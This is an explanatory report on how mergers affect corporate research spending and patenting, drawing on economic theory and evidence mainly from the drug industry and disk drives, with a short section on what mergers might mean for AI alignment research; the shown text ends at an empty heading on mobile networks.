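# How mergers affect corporate research, and what that implies for AI alignment research

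## What counts as a merger's effect on research, and how is it measured?

A merger is the combination of two companies into one, or the purchase of one company by another. In a purchase, the buyer is the acquirer and the company it buys is the target. Many targets employ researchers, and once the deal closes the new owner may increase funding for their work, leave it alone, move it into its own laboratory or stop it. Economists have studied these outcomes for about four decades, often in drug companies. These outcomes now also matter for AI companies, some of whose staff do alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and on checking that they do.

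Studies of how mergers affect research often disagree, partly because they define "merger" and "research" differently and compare merged companies with different groups of other companies.

### Kinds of deal

Competition lawyers sort mergers by what the two companies sell. A horizontal merger joins companies at the same level of production or distribution. Salop and Culley (2015) include companies that do not compete yet but might. This is the important case for research, because a drug company with a medicine on the market and a laboratory testing a rival compound are potential competitors long before the second medicine exists. A vertical merger joins companies at different levels of a supply chain, such as a manufacturer and one of its distributors (Cornerstone Research, 2021). A conglomerate merger joins companies whose businesses are related in neither way. For example, Booking Holdings,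 which dominates online hotel booking in Europe, tried to buy eTraveli, which mainly sells flights. According to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*, the two businesses had no horizontal overlap, but the European Commission prohibited the deal, and the EU's General Court upheld the prohibition in September 2026.

A merger's effect on research depends on the type of deal because the companies' incentives differ. *Mergers and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2025) surveys the theory and treats horizontal and vertical deals separately for that reason. It lists the effect of conglomerate mergers on innovation among the subjects that still need work. A study that averages over all three types may report a small effect because large effects of opposite sign offset each other.

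Purchases of start-ups by established companies should be considered separately from other mergers. The buyer may want to continue the start-up's project or to end it. But some founders begin their research only because they hope to sell the company later, as Lefouili and Madio point out, so the prospect of a sale encourages research years before any deal. A study that compares research just before a purchase with research just after it will miss this effect.

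In an acquihire, the buyer mainly wants the staff. The AI industry has developed a version in which nobody buys the company. National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust* describes the usual structure, in which a large company hires the founders and leading researchers, pays the start-up a substantial fee, and often takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In 2025 Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion for such a licence from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive and several researchers. In a similar case, Microsoft hired almost all the staff of the AI company Inflection in March 2024. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled in *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* that the arrangement was a merger situation under British law, but had no realistic prospect of substantially lessening competition.

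American practice is less settled. The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq* describes a Justice Department inquiry into whether the chipmaker Nvidia used this structure to avoid merger review, and notes that such deals often escape the automatic checks that ordinary mergers face. A sample of mergers notified to regulators will therefore leave out most of these deals. It can also be hard to say what the "target" is afterwards. Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer went to Nvidia, but Groq still sells cloud computing and was raising money in August 2026.

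Finally, US regulators will sometimes accept a merger between competitors if the target would otherwise collapse, but they ask for strong proof. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) lists conditions including a grave probability of business failure and little or no prospect of restructuring in bankruptcy. If the target was about to close, a study of the merger's effect on research should compare the outcome with having no laboratory at all, so a buyer that keeps half the researchers has saved those jobs.

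### What a study can count

The most obvious measure is spending on research and development (R&D), but spending is only an input to research. Szücs (2011), in *M&A and R&D*, followed 265 acquirers and 133 targets in deals from 1990 to 2009, and notes that spending shows a company's willingness to invest in innovation rather than its success. For example, if two companies were running the same experiment and the merged company runs it once, spending falls without any loss of knowledge.

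To compare companies of different sizes, economists use R&D intensity, which is R&D spending divided by sales. A change in either spending or sales changes the ratio, so it can fall after a merger even if research spending stays the same. For example, a company with sales of 1,000 that spends 100 on research has an intensity of 10%. If a merger raises its sales to 1,250 and it still spends 100, its intensity drops to 8%.

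Combining two companies' accounts can also make R&D appear to fall as a share of sales when neither company has cut its spending. In Szücs's sample the average target spent close to 13% of sales on R&D before the deal and the average acquirer almost 8%. Suppose an acquirer with sales of 1,000 spends 80 and a target with sales of 100 spends 13. Together they spend 93 on sales of 1,100, or about 8.5%. Comparing that figure with the target's earlier 13% would wrongly suggest a large cut. Szücs drops the year of the merger from his data to avoid measuring this effect, and builds separate comparison groups for acquirers and targets. But he can follow a target only if it continues to exist as a company with its own figures, so his data omit the targets that buyers dissolved completely, which may well be the ones whose research changed most.

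Total R&D is also a poor guide to research in the narrow sense, because most R&D spending goes to development. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which sets international definitions for R&D statistics, divides R&D into three activities. Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular application in view, while applied research seeks it for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and adds some more, to make or improve products and processes. Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) put development's share of US companies' R&D at 62% in 1958 and at nearly 80% for most of this century.

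In the drug industry, large late-stage clinical trials, which test nearly finished medicines on many patients, count as development and dominate R&D budgets. If a company spends 20% of its R&D budget on research and 80% on development, halving its research would cut total R&D by 10%. Ending a failed trial that took up 10% of the budget would cut the total by the same amount and leave research unchanged. Many merger studies have data only on total R&D, so they can't be used to distinguish between these cases.

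Patents are the standard measure of research output. *Firm Boundaries Matter* (Seru, 2014) measures the scale of a company's research by its number of patents, and novelty by the average number of later patents that cite each one. Both figures come from public records that go back decades. But companies also protect results by secrecy, as the Frascati Manual notes, and a new owner's lawyers may file more or fewer patents for the same research. Citations take years to accumulate, and average citations can rise when a company stops patenting its minor ideas. Acquirers in Seru's sample also formed more alliances and joint ventures after the deal, so some of the work that disappeared from the target's patents may have continued with partners.

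Where public records track individual projects, as they do for drugs in clinical trials, researchers can check whether each project reached its next milestone after the deal. This comes closer to the practical question than any company-wide total. It still doesn't show why a project stopped, since most drug candidates fail regardless of who owns them.

Patents also name their inventors, so economists can track individual people. They measure the exit rate, which is the share of inventors who stop patenting altogether, and the departure rate, which is the share who move to another employer. Seru collected inventors' names by hand to find out whether a company's output fell because the inventive people left or because they stayed and invented less. These measures miss anyone who does research without patenting it. An inventor who "exits" may have retired, become a manager, or moved to a field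 where researchers publish everything instead of patenting it.

Counting scientific papers captures some of the early-stage research that patents miss. According to the Frascati Manual, the results of basic research are usually published in journals or circulated among colleagues, while business results tend to be kept secret or protected as intellectual property. But paper counts can't distinguish a merged company that forbids its scientists to publish from one that has dismissed them.

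### Merging companies were different to begin with

A fall in research after a set of mergers doesn't show that the mergers caused it, even if research is measured well, because companies do not merge at random. In Szücs's dataset, the merging companies spent over 20 times as much on R&D as the average company and had over 10 times as many employees. Acquirers were more profitable than average, and targets were less profitable.

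Less visible differences between merging firms and other firms cause more trouble. A drug company often looks for a partner because its pipeline, the set of medicines it has in development, is failing. Its R&D would have shrunk anyway as the failed projects ended, but a simple before-and-after comparison attributes the decline to the merger. The bias can also favor mergers. Seru notes that conglomerates may seek out firms that have yet to develop their promising ideas, which would make mergers look good for research, or firms that have already developed their one big idea, which would make mergers look bad.

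The usual remedy has two parts. The first is matching: for each merging company, the economist finds one or more companies that did not merge but looked much the same beforehand. The second is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in the other. An invented example shows the arithmetic, with average R&D spending set at 100 before the deals:

| | Before | After | Change |
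|---|---|---|---|
| Merging companies | 100 | 85 | −15 |
| Matched companies | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Estimated effect of merging | | | −10 |

With M for merging companies, C for the matched ones and Y for spending, the estimate is (Y<sub>M,after</sub> − Y<sub>M,before</sub>) − (Y<sub>C,after</sub> − Y<sub>C,before</sub>), or −15 − (−5) = −10. Something, perhaps a recession, lowered spending by 5 in both groups, and the method subtracts that drop.

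Matching on many characteristics is awkward, so economists usually compress them into a propensity score, the estimated probability that a company with those characteristics would merge. Szücs calculates the score from each company's R&D intensity, R&D growth, assets, workforce and profitability in the year before the deal, then matches companies in three ways. The first picks the single most similar company from the same year. The second requires the same year and industry, which leaves fewer candidates, so one company may be matched to several merging companies. The third accepts up to three companies from any year or industry, provided their scores are almost identical to the merging company's. Stricter rules give closer matches but noisier estimates. If all three methods give the same answer, the result does not depend on one matching rule. But they all use the same recorded characteristics,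 so they would share any error caused by something the accounts do not record.

The weak point is the assumption that, without the merger, the merging companies would have followed the same path as their matches, which in the example means slipping to 95. No one can check this directly. If their managers knew of bad trial results that had not yet reached the accounts, and spending would have fallen to 88 even without the merger, then the merger reduced spending by only 3, and the estimate of 10 is more than three times the true effect. If the companies had instead been about to expand to 105, the true loss would be 20. Last year's accounts can look the same in both cases.

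A separate problem is that a merger can also change research at the comparison companies, because the best matches for a merging company are often its competitors. Lefouili and Madio describe models in which rivals invest more after a merger because they pick up customers from it. Suppose research is at 85 in the merging companies and 95 in the matched companies, but would have been at 92 in both without the mergers. The mergers have then lowered research by 7 in the merging companies and raised it by 3 in their rivals, but the method gives a loss of 10 for the merging companies.

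### Using mergers that failed

A better comparison group would be companies that somebody wanted to buy. Seru built one from friendly mergers that were announced and then abandoned. He read news accounts of each failed deal and kept only those that had collapsed for reasons unrelated to the target's research, such as deals that fell through around the stock market crash of October 1987. These targets had presumably attracted buyers for the same reasons as the targets of completed deals, including reasons no database records. If deals survived or failed by chance, the abandoned targets show what the acquired companies would have done on their own.

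The design is limited because it relies on a reader's judgement of why a deal fell through and leaves a small, rather unusual set of companies. A failed bid may also change the target, since shareholders may press its managers to improve results. Seru answers that such pressure should have shown up in all the mergers he studied, whereas the gap in novelty appeared only where the buyer was diversifying into a different line of business. This argument is reasonable but indirect. Koh, Wang and You (2020) also compared completed with withdrawn deals and reached a similar finding for targets. The method needs more care with horizontal mergers, because regulators block the deals with the most serious overlap, and deals blocked for that reason are a poor comparison for those that went through.

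Another way to deal with selection is to study a wave of mergers with an outside cause. Creanza uses the great American merger wave at the turn of the twentieth century, and argues that companies combined because of legal incentives and price wars in the depression of 1893–1897, not because of their prospects for innovation. These mergers are a distant comparison for today's, since few of the companies had anything like a modern research laboratory.

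### Alignment research

Alignment research, as defined at the start, covers quite different kinds of work. One example is training a language model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Another is examining a model's internal computations for signs that it is pursuing an aim its developers didn't give it. The first also makes a product easier to sell, while the second may produce nothing a customer would notice, at least for some years. When one AI company absorbs another, the new owner may have two groups doing such work and keep only one, or may move the researchers to products. It may also give them larger models and more computing power. People who expect cuts usually assume that the work is slow to produce benefits, earns little and is easy to drop, which is plausible for the second example but doubtful for the first.

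A merger's effect on alignment research will be harder to measure than its effect on drug research. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment, there is no public register of projects, and much of the work never becomes a patent. Papers and the job moves of named researchers are the evidence most likely to remain available after a deal, but a change in publication policy can stop the papers.

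## Why might a merged company do less research, or more?

In economic theory, a merger can raise or lower what a company spends on a research project, because it changes how much the project would be worth to the company if it succeeded.

### Competition before and after a discovery

Kenneth Arrow (1962) compared a monopolist with a company that faces strong competition. The monopolist's new product would take sales from its old one, so it gains only the difference between the two profits. The other company has almost no profit to lose, so it gains nearly the full value of the new product. Economists call the monopolist's weaker incentive the replacement effect. Joseph Schumpeter (1942) argued that market power encourages innovation, because a company with few rivals can keep more of what its discoveries earn.

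An invented example shows how a merger can either stop research or make it worthwhile. A drug company earns 60 from an existing medicine. A new compound would cost 70 to develop and earn 100, but would make the old medicine worthless. The company's earnings would rise by only 40, so it doesn't develop the compound. A newcomer with no existing medicine would earn the full 100, so it goes ahead. If the two merged, the project would add only 40 and would stop. Now suppose the two stay separate, but a third company would copy the new medicine and cut the newcomer's earnings to 50. The newcomer could no longer recover the 70. Merging with the copier would restore its earnings to 100 and make the project worthwhile again.

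Arrow's argument is about competition before an innovation and Schumpeter's is about competition after it, as Lefouili and Madio explain, so the two don't contradict each other.

Economists who tested these ideas usually measured competition by the number of companies or by how easily customers could switch between products. But a merger also puts two laboratories under one owner, who decides what both will do. Neither measure captures this, so economists have built separate models of mergers.

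### Two laboratories with one owner

*A Simple Model of Mergers and Innovation* (Federico, Langus and Valletti, 2017) considers several identical companies, each with one laboratory trying to discover the same new product. None of them sells anything yet, so there is no replacement effect. Each company chooses how much effort to put in. More effort raises its chance of success, but each further increase in that chance costs more than the last. If only one company succeeds, it earns 1. If two succeed, each earns δ (delta), which is at most a half. If three or more succeed, competition reduces everyone's profit to zero.

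Then two of the companies merge. Before the merger, a laboratory that succeeded at the same time as one rival still earned δ, partly by taking customers from that rival. After the merger, the two laboratories have the same owner, and a second discovery of the same product adds nothing to the owner's profit because one success is enough to charge a monopoly price. The owner therefore has less reason to fund two attempts, and cuts effort in both laboratories. If δ is zero, effort stays the same, because an independent laboratory would also have gained nothing from being the second to succeed.

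The companies outside the merger now face weaker competition for the discovery, so they try harder. In a numerical example from Federico and colleagues, with δ close to zero, this response is too small to make up for the loss unless the industry has about 30 companies or more. Consumers lose even where effort doesn't change, because two successful laboratories with one owner do not compete on price.

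The size of the effect is easier to see in an illustration with two laboratories and invented payoffs. Each laboratory chooses its probability of success, p, and pays cp²/2 for it, where a higher c means more expensive research. A sole success earns 1. If both succeed, rivals earn 0.25 each, while a merged company earns 1 in total. If the other laboratory succeeds with probability q, an independent company chooses p to make this as large as possible:

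p[(1 − q) + 0.25q] − cp²/2

Each company does best when a slightly higher chance of success is worth exactly what it costs, which is when 1 − 0.75q = cp. Both companies face the same problem, so p = q = 1/(c + 0.75). The merged company gains nothing from a second success, so its condition for each laboratory is 1 − q = cp. If it treats the two laboratories alike, p = 1/(c + 1). With c = 2, the merger lowers each laboratory's chance of success from 36.4% to 33.3%, and the chance of at least one success from 59.5% to 55.6%.

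Denicolò and Polo (2018), in *Duplicative research, mergers and innovation*, object to the assumption that the merged company treats its laboratories alike. If two laboratories look for the same product, both may find it, which wastes the money spent on the second discovery. The company can avoid this by giving the whole budget to one laboratory. Splitting the budget is better only if returns to research diminish fast enough. Specifically, the probability of failure must be a log-convex function of spending, meaning that each extra dollar reduces the remaining chance of failure by a smaller percentage than the dollar before it.

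If c = 0.9 in the illustration, this condition fails. The merged company would earn a profit of 0.526 with equal effort in both laboratories, but 1 − 0.45 = 0.55 if it closed one and funded the other until success was certain. It therefore closes one, and its total spending rises.

| | Chance of success in each laboratory | Total spending | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2, two rivals | 0.364 | 0.26 | 59.5% |
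| c = 2, merged | 0.333 | 0.22 | 55.6% |
| c = 0.9, two rivals | 0.606 | 0.33 | 84.5% |
| c = 0.9, merged | 1 and 0 | 0.45 | 100% |

These figures also show that the choice of measure matters. With c = 2, spending falls by 16%, but the chance of a discovery falls by only about 4 percentage points. With c = 0.9, the expected number of successes falls from 1.21 to 1, so a patent count would show a decline even though the discovery had become certain.

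In Denicolò and Polo's own version, rivals who both succeed each earn half the prize instead of a quarter, but the merged company closes a laboratory at the same point, once the prize is at least twice the cost of certain success. Mergers therefore reduce effort on less valuable discoveries and increase it on more valuable ones.

The 100% in the table comes from a cost formula that lets a company buy certain success, which no drug company can do. Federico and colleagues rule this out by making certainty infinitely expensive. Denicolò and Polo point out that a cost formula without certainty can be made almost identical to their own, so the reversal still holds. The assumption that the laboratories succeed or fail independently matters more. If they tend to fail together, keeping both open gives less protection against failure, and a merger is more likely to help. If one tends to succeed where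 the other fails, closing either raises the risk of failure more.

Three economists working at the European Commission, including Valletti, its chief competition economist, wrote the 2017 paper. In the same year, the Commission allowed the chemical companies Dow and DuPont to merge only on conditions meant to protect innovation. Denicolò and Polo say that the theory played a major role in the decision. In *The Innovation Theory of Harm* (2019), they argue that the theory's foundations are too fragile to justify radical changes in policy, though they think authorities should keep examining how mergers affect innovation.

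A more recent model, in *Mergers and Investments in New Products* (D’Annunzio, Jullien and colleagues, 2026), allows the two laboratories to discover different products, with some customers preferring one and some the other. A merged company may then earn more from two products than from one. In this model, with only two companies in the market, a merger raises effort if the second product adds more to the merged company's profit than an independent company would earn when both succeed. Suppose, in the illustration with c = 2, that a merged company with two successes earns 1.4 instead of 1. The second success adds 0.4, which is more than the 0.25 an independent company would earn, so p rises to 0.385 after the merger instead of falling to 0.333.

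Consumers may still be worse off, since the extra profit comes partly from higher prices. D'Annunzio and colleagues simulated mergers that left one company in the market and found that consumers gained in only a small set of cases. Consumers lost in every simulation where a third company remained outside the merger.

### Knowledge that rivals share

The models above leave out spillovers, the benefits of a company's research that go to others who did not pay for it. An independent company has no reason to count those benefits when it sets its research budget. If it merges with a company that receives them, the merged company will count them, so the merger can raise research spending. Economists call this internalising the spillover.

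In the illustration with c = 2, suppose that each success also gives the other company know-how worth 0.2. Two rivals ignore this benefit to each other and keep p at 0.364. A merged company counts it and sets p at 0.4, so the chance of at least one discovery rises to 64%. A spillover of about 0.09 would cancel the reduction in p that the merger otherwise causes. Published alignment research probably has large spillovers, because competitors can use a method for testing AI systems as soon as they read about it.

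Information about which approaches work also spills over between companies. Lefouili and Madio describe a model by Das and colleagues (2024) in which two companies don't know whether a line of research can succeed. Each can learn from the other's attempts, so each has a reason to let the other go first. A merged company has no such reason to wait, so it reaches the first discovery sooner. If research is cheap, it then looks for a second. At moderate costs, it stops after the first, although separate companies might have continued.

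A merger can also let a company use one discovery in more places. A manufacturing process that saves $1 per unit is worth $100 to a factory that makes 100 units and $250 to a group that makes 250. According to *Mergers and innovation sharing* (Denicolò and Polo, 2021), this kind of sharing can make a merger between competitors good for competition. But in a model by Motta and Tarantino (2021) that Lefouili and Madio discuss, merged companies raise their prices and so sell less. A process that saves money on each unit is then worth less to them, so they spend less on such processes.

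### Variety of approaches

Closing one of a merged company's laboratories does little harm if another is doing the same work. If the two are trying different approaches, however, closing one removes an independent chance of success. In 1998 the US Department of Justice opposed a merger between the defence companies Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, partly out of concern for the diversity of their research.

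Letina (2016) studied how companies choose among projects that are equally likely to succeed but differ in cost. As Lefouili and Madio summarise the reasoning, cheap projects attract the most competitors, so a company that succeeds with one will probably have to share the market. Some companies therefore choose more expensive projects that fewer rivals will attempt. A merger weakens competition, which gives companies less reason to choose these projects, so they try fewer approaches and duplicate one another less. Gilbert (2019) modelled companies that choose how many projects to run and also found that mergers reduce diversity. But when he added spillovers that help imitators or make follow-on inventions possible, mergers could raise research spending and benefit consumers.

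Moraga-González and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion by holding each company's research budget fixed. In their model, companies divide the budget between two projects, one more profitable than the other. A company that puts more into the profitable project makes its rival less likely to win that project but more likely to win the other. Competing companies ignore these effects on each other and crowd into the profitable project. A merged company takes them into account and moves some money to the other project. This benefits consumers if the inventor can more easily keep the value of the more profitable project for itself than the value of the other.

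These models assume that companies know their options. Two teams often disagree about which approach is promising, and a new owner who keeps only one team usually adopts that team's view. If the owner picks the wrong team, nobody may discover the mistake, because the people who would have tried the other approach are working on something else.

### The prospect of selling the company

A start-up that competes with an established company will earn less than a monopolist would. If it sells itself to that company, the two avoid competing, and the start-up may receive part of the extra profit. The possibility of a sale therefore gives the start-up more reason to do the research, an effect economists call innovation for buyout.

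*Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) gives a numerical example in which a start-up tries to invent a perfect substitute for an established company's product. A monopolist earns 1/4, while two competitors earn 1/9 each, so selling the start-up to the established company after the invention adds 1/36 to their joint profit. The start-up invests enough for an 11.1% chance of success if the law forbids the sale, and for a 13.8% chance if the law allows it and the start-up can bargain for the whole extra 1/36.

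If the established company keeps the whole gain, the start-up invests almost exactly as much as under a ban. The established company invests less, because it can buy a successful start-up instead of blocking it with its own invention. The chance that anyone succeeds is 11.6%, slightly below the 11.75% under a ban. Even under the ban, the established company's chance of success is below 1%. The replacement effect is extreme because the established company already earns the monopoly profit and the invention is useful to it only for keeping the start-up out.

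Letina and colleagues then let both companies choose between different projects, and find that a ban on acquisitions either lowers the chance of innovation or leaves it unchanged. Under a ban the established company does more research, but the extra research goes only to projects the start-up is already trying. The chance stays the same when, for example, inventions are valuable enough to the established company that it tries a wider range of projects than the start-up.

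The incentive may also weaken over time. Lefouili and Madio describe a model of repeated takeovers, developed by Denicolò and Polo (2023), in which the hope of being bought encourages start-ups to innovate at first. But each purchase strengthens the buyer's hold on the market, which gives later start-ups less reason to innovate, whether or not the buyer acquires them. Denicolò and Polo conclude that authorities might allow early purchases but should become stricter as the buyer becomes more dominant.

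### When a buyer stops a project or rescues it

A company that buys a start-up may stop a project that the start-up would have continued. Suppose an established company earns 100 and the start-up's product would cost 30 to develop. If the start-up stays independent and develops the product, it earns 50 and the established company's profit falls to 40. An owner of both products would earn 120. The start-up would go ahead on its own, since 50 is more than 30. After a purchase, the project would add only 20 to the owner's profit and cost 30, so the owner stops it. The established company would pay up to 60 to avoid the competition, and the start-up is worth only 20 on its own, so any price between 20 and 60 benefits both. Economists call such a deal a killer acquisition, and they have tried to measure how common these deals are in the drug industry.

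But some start-ups could not have finished their projects. Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2022), in *Shelving or Developing?*, cite a survey in which 69% of American start-ups that applied for finance received less than they asked for, compared with 54% of mature companies. In their model, the start-up needs outside money to develop a product that would compete with the established company's. Lenders worry that its managers will use the money for their own benefit, and refuse if the temptation is too strong. The established company has enough money to develop the product itself. A purchase before the start-up looks for finance can therefore have four results:

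| | Buyer develops the project | Buyer stops the project |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up could have raised the money | The product reaches the market, but without competition between the two companies | The market loses a product |
| Start-up could not have raised the money | The market gains a product it would not have had | Nothing changes |

Lenders know whether a start-up can raise the money it needs, but the buyer and the competition authority do not. The authority can learn something from the price. A start-up that could raise the money would refuse a low offer, so one that accepts a low offer had no good alternative. Either kind would accept a high offer. Fumagalli and colleagues recommend that authorities block high-price purchases, even though some would benefit consumers. Buyers would then have to make low offers, which only the start-ups that need rescuing would accept.

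A more lenient merger rule is sometimes better for purchases made after the start-up has raised its money and developed the product, because lenders who expect a profitable sale at that stage are more willing to finance the start-up at the beginning. Fumagalli and colleagues attach several conditions to this result, including that the start-up has enough bargaining power and that an earlier buyer would have stopped the project.

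### Debt, savings targets and integration

Most of these models assume that a merged company can pay for any project worth more than it costs, and that its laboratories work as well after the deal as before. Both assumptions are often false in real mergers.

Buyers often borrow to pay for the target. A company that borrows $10 billion at 6% owes $600 million a year in interest, whether or not its research is going well. Managers can cut research quickly without losing this year's sales, so they may cover the interest by stopping projects that would have paid for themselves in the long run. Fumagalli and colleagues assume that the buyer has plenty of money. A buyer that has spent its money on the purchase is less likely to rescue projects the target couldn't fund.

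Buyers also tend to promise shareholders a specific amount of savings by a specific date. Dismissing researchers saves money at once, while the harm to research may not appear for years. Some evidence fits this account. Valentini (2012), whose study Lefouili and Madio summarise, followed American makers of medical devices and photographic equipment from 1988 to 1996. Companies that merged obtained more patents, but those patents had less impact and were less original. He suggests that merging both made the companies more efficient and pushed managers towards short-term results. The findings fit that explanation but cannot confirm it, because companies that simply filed more patents on minor ideas would show the same pattern.

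Finally, a merger takes up researchers' time. They may have to move offices, change computer systems and defend their projects to new managers, and some will leave. But they may also get better equipment or colleagues who can solve a problem they had been stuck on. Even fairly small changes like these can matter as much as the incentives described above. In the illustration with c = 2, the merger lowers each laboratory's chance of success from 0.364 to 0.333 if the cost of research stays the same. If the merger also made research 12.5% cheaper, the chance would return to 0.364. If disruption made research 12.5% more expensive, it would fall to 0.308.

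## Do companies spend less on research and patent less after merging?

*The Effect of Takeover Activity on Corporate Research and Development* (Hall, 1987) found that when one manufacturer bought another, the acquisition did not cause a cut in R&D spending. American companies were buying one another in large numbers in the 1980s, and many people thought that this made managers cut research to improve short-term results. In a dataset of all acquisitions of publicly traded US manufacturers over the previous ten years, R&D spending at companies bought by other manufacturers, and at their buyers, followed roughly the same pattern as the rest of the sector. These buyers also valued the target's past research more highly than the stock market did, which suggests that they meant to use it. Privately held buyers were making more and larger purchases than before, but they mostly bought companies that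 did little research, so they had little to cut.

Hall's result is an average over many kinds of deal, and her data end soon after the latest ones, so they would not include cuts made later. Economists who followed merging companies for longer have mostly found a decline, though some found no change or an increase.

### Large mergers in many industries

Szücs drew his sample from mergers that companies had notified to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the European Commission. Companies have to notify only fairly large deals, so the sample leaves out minor purchases. It covers 38 industry groups, and a quarter of the observations are in chemicals, which includes drugs. Szücs estimated the effects on acquirers and targets separately for each of the six years after the merger, whereas earlier economists had measured one effect for both together.

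The targets' R&D spending had been growing by more than 10% a year before the deal. Growth slowed immediately, and two years after the deal it was about 1%. Compared with the single most similar company, a target's R&D growth was 8.5 percentage points lower in the first year, 10 points lower in the second, and about 8 points lower in the third and fourth. The gap narrowed to 4 points in the fifth year, and by the sixth it was too small to distinguish from chance.

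These yearly gaps add up. The matched companies' R&D had been growing by about 13% a year before the deals. A budget of 100 growing at that rate would reach 184 after five years. With growth reduced by Szücs's estimates, it would reach 129, which is 30% less. The average target therefore still increased its research budget after the merger, but much more slowly.

The acquirers' R&D growth was no different from that of their matches in the first two years. In the fifth year it was 9 to 12 points lower, depending on the matching method. The gap was smaller in the other years, and it could have been due to chance when each acquirer was matched with only the most similar company.

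R&D intensity fell in both groups. For acquirers it went from 7.5% of sales one year after the merger to 4.6% six years after, and for targets from about 13% before the merger to 7%. Szücs concludes that both had much less incentive to innovate, but his figures support a weaker claim for acquirers. Their average R&D spending grew by at least 2.5% every year, so their intensity fell because sales grew faster. Even with a flat research budget, sales would have to rise by 63% to lower intensity from 7.5% to 4.6%. Some of the change may also come from companies dropping out of the later years of the data.

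These figures come from a 2011 draft. Szücs published the study in 2014, and Lefouili and Madio report the significant drop in acquirers' R&D intensity in their summary of the published version. Growth in sales affects this result more than any of Szücs's other results. The slowdown at targets is better evidence of a change in research because it shows up in the spending itself.

Szücs got similar results from all three of his matching methods, but none found similar companies in the same industry as the merging ones. When he required matches to be from the same industry and year, the typical acquirer had about 28 times the assets of its match. The other two methods found companies of similar size but from any industry, so a drug company's match might be a car maker. Szücs adjusted for differences between industries, but this helps only if merging and non-merging companies in an industry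 would have changed in the same way without the mergers.

### Drug companies and their rivals

Studies of a single industry avoid this problem. Ornaghi (2009), in *Mergers and innovation in big pharma*, examined 27 mergers between drug companies from 1988 to 2004. Lefouili and Madio report that acquirers spent less on R&D afterwards, both in total and as a share of revenue, so growing sales cannot explain the result. The acquirers also obtained fewer patents, including fewer important ones. Before the deals, the merging companies had followed much the same path as the companies they were matched with, and they fell behind only afterwards. This makes it less likely that they were already in decline, though their managers could have known about failing drugs that had not yet affected the budget. With only 27 mergers, a few such cases could change the average noticeably.

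*How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) uses a larger sample of 65 drug mergers that the European Commission examined between 1991 and 2007. The Commission's published decisions describe the markets each merger affected and the companies active in them, which let Haucap and colleagues also study the merging companies' rivals and compare both groups with similar companies unaffected by any merger.

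*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions* (Haucap and Stiebale, 2023) reports that within four years, patenting fell by more than 40% at the merging companies and by 25% at their rivals. The decline at the merging companies was larger in the fourth year than in the third. FiercePharma's *It's official* quotes Haucap and Stiebale as saying that rivals' R&D spending also fell by more than 20%.

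The fall at rivals is surprising because, in the model by Federico and colleagues, rivals respond to a merger by putting more effort into research. Haucap and colleagues explain the fall with a model in which a merger has two opposite effects. With weaker competition, a better product wins fewer customers from other companies, which makes research less rewarding. But each remaining company may sell more, so it can spread the cost of research over more sales. In their model, the first effect is more likely to outweigh the second where research is expensive relative to its returns and products are close substitutes, which is often true of drugs.

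Other industries show a similar pattern. Stiebale and Szücs (2022), whose work Lefouili and Madio review, studied the rivals of companies in 194 mergers that the European Commission cleared between 1999 and 2007. The rivals raised their markups, the gap between price and cost, by 2–4% relative to matched companies. Their investment and innovation began to decline about two years after the merger. Rivals don't share in the merged company's cost savings, so their higher markups probably reflect weaker competition. Stiebale and Szücs did not measure research at the merging companies.

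Another possible explanation for the decline in drug research is that companies merge when a field is running out of good ideas. Research would then fall at the merging companies and their rivals even without a merger. Matching companies on their past patents does not rule this out.

The decline was concentrated in technology fields where both companies had patented before the merger. This counts against disruption or debt as the main cause, since a company short of money or busy with integration would probably have cut back in other fields too. The theory of overlapping laboratories predicts this pattern, but it could also arise because companies might be especially likely to merge when they share a declining field.

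In *Evaluating Mergers in the Presence of Dynamic Competition Using Impacts on Rivals*, Filson, Olfati and Radoniqi studied how large drug mergers affected competitors' share prices. The more the rivals' shares gained, the lower the merged company's R&D intensity was afterwards. They see this as a sign of softer competition, which would raise rivals' profits and reduce the need for research. Investors may also have bought rivals' shares because they expected the merged company to struggle.

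When rivals also cut back in response to a merger, comparing the merging companies with them understates the merger's effect. For example, if patenting falls by 40% at the merging companies and by 25% at their rivals, the comparison shows a loss of only 15 percentage points.

### Disk drives and flat screens

The main evidence of a gain comes from hard disk drives. Five companies made them in 2010, and two mergers reduced the number to three. Bennato and colleagues (2021) compared the disk-drive makers with makers of flash memory, a competing way of storing data, to estimate what would have happened without the mergers. According to Lefouili and Madio, the study found that R&D spending rose, patents fell, and each patent received more citations. Haucap and Stiebale instead report that it found spending, patents and new products all rose at some of the companies, with mixed results for the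 others.

Both summaries include higher research spending, but the mergers may not have caused it. Flash memory was replacing disks in many computers at the time, and disk makers might have spent more to keep up even if they had stayed separate.

Igami and Uetake (2020) studied the same industry from 1996 to 2016 with a structural model. They used companies' decisions to estimate how much each would gain from research, entering the market, leaving it or merging, and then simulated what the companies would have done under different merger rules. The incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of companies goes from one to two or three, and changes little from the fourth company onwards. Haucap and Stiebale note that losing a competitor never increases innovation in this model.

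This may explain why the fall from five companies to three did no visible harm. Most of the change happened on the flat part of the curve, where any loss would be small and easy to miss. Igami and Uetake conclude that the usual American practice of blocking mergers when there are three or fewer companies is about right. Haucap and Stiebale think authorities should often worry about mergers when there are more companies than that, especially if one of the merging companies is relatively large.

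The number of companies does not always have such a regular effect. Igami and colleagues (2024) simulated mergers between makers of liquid crystal displays, used in televisions and laptops, with data from 2001 to 2011. Some mergers that reduced seven companies to six raised the incentive to innovate by 1.3% to 5.1%, while others raised it by less than 1%, depending on which companies merged. Across all possible mergers, the average incentive rose when six companies became five or five became four, and fell in all other cases. Lefouili and Madio note that every simulated merger made society worse off overall, including those that increased innovation.

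### Mobile networks and foreign buyers

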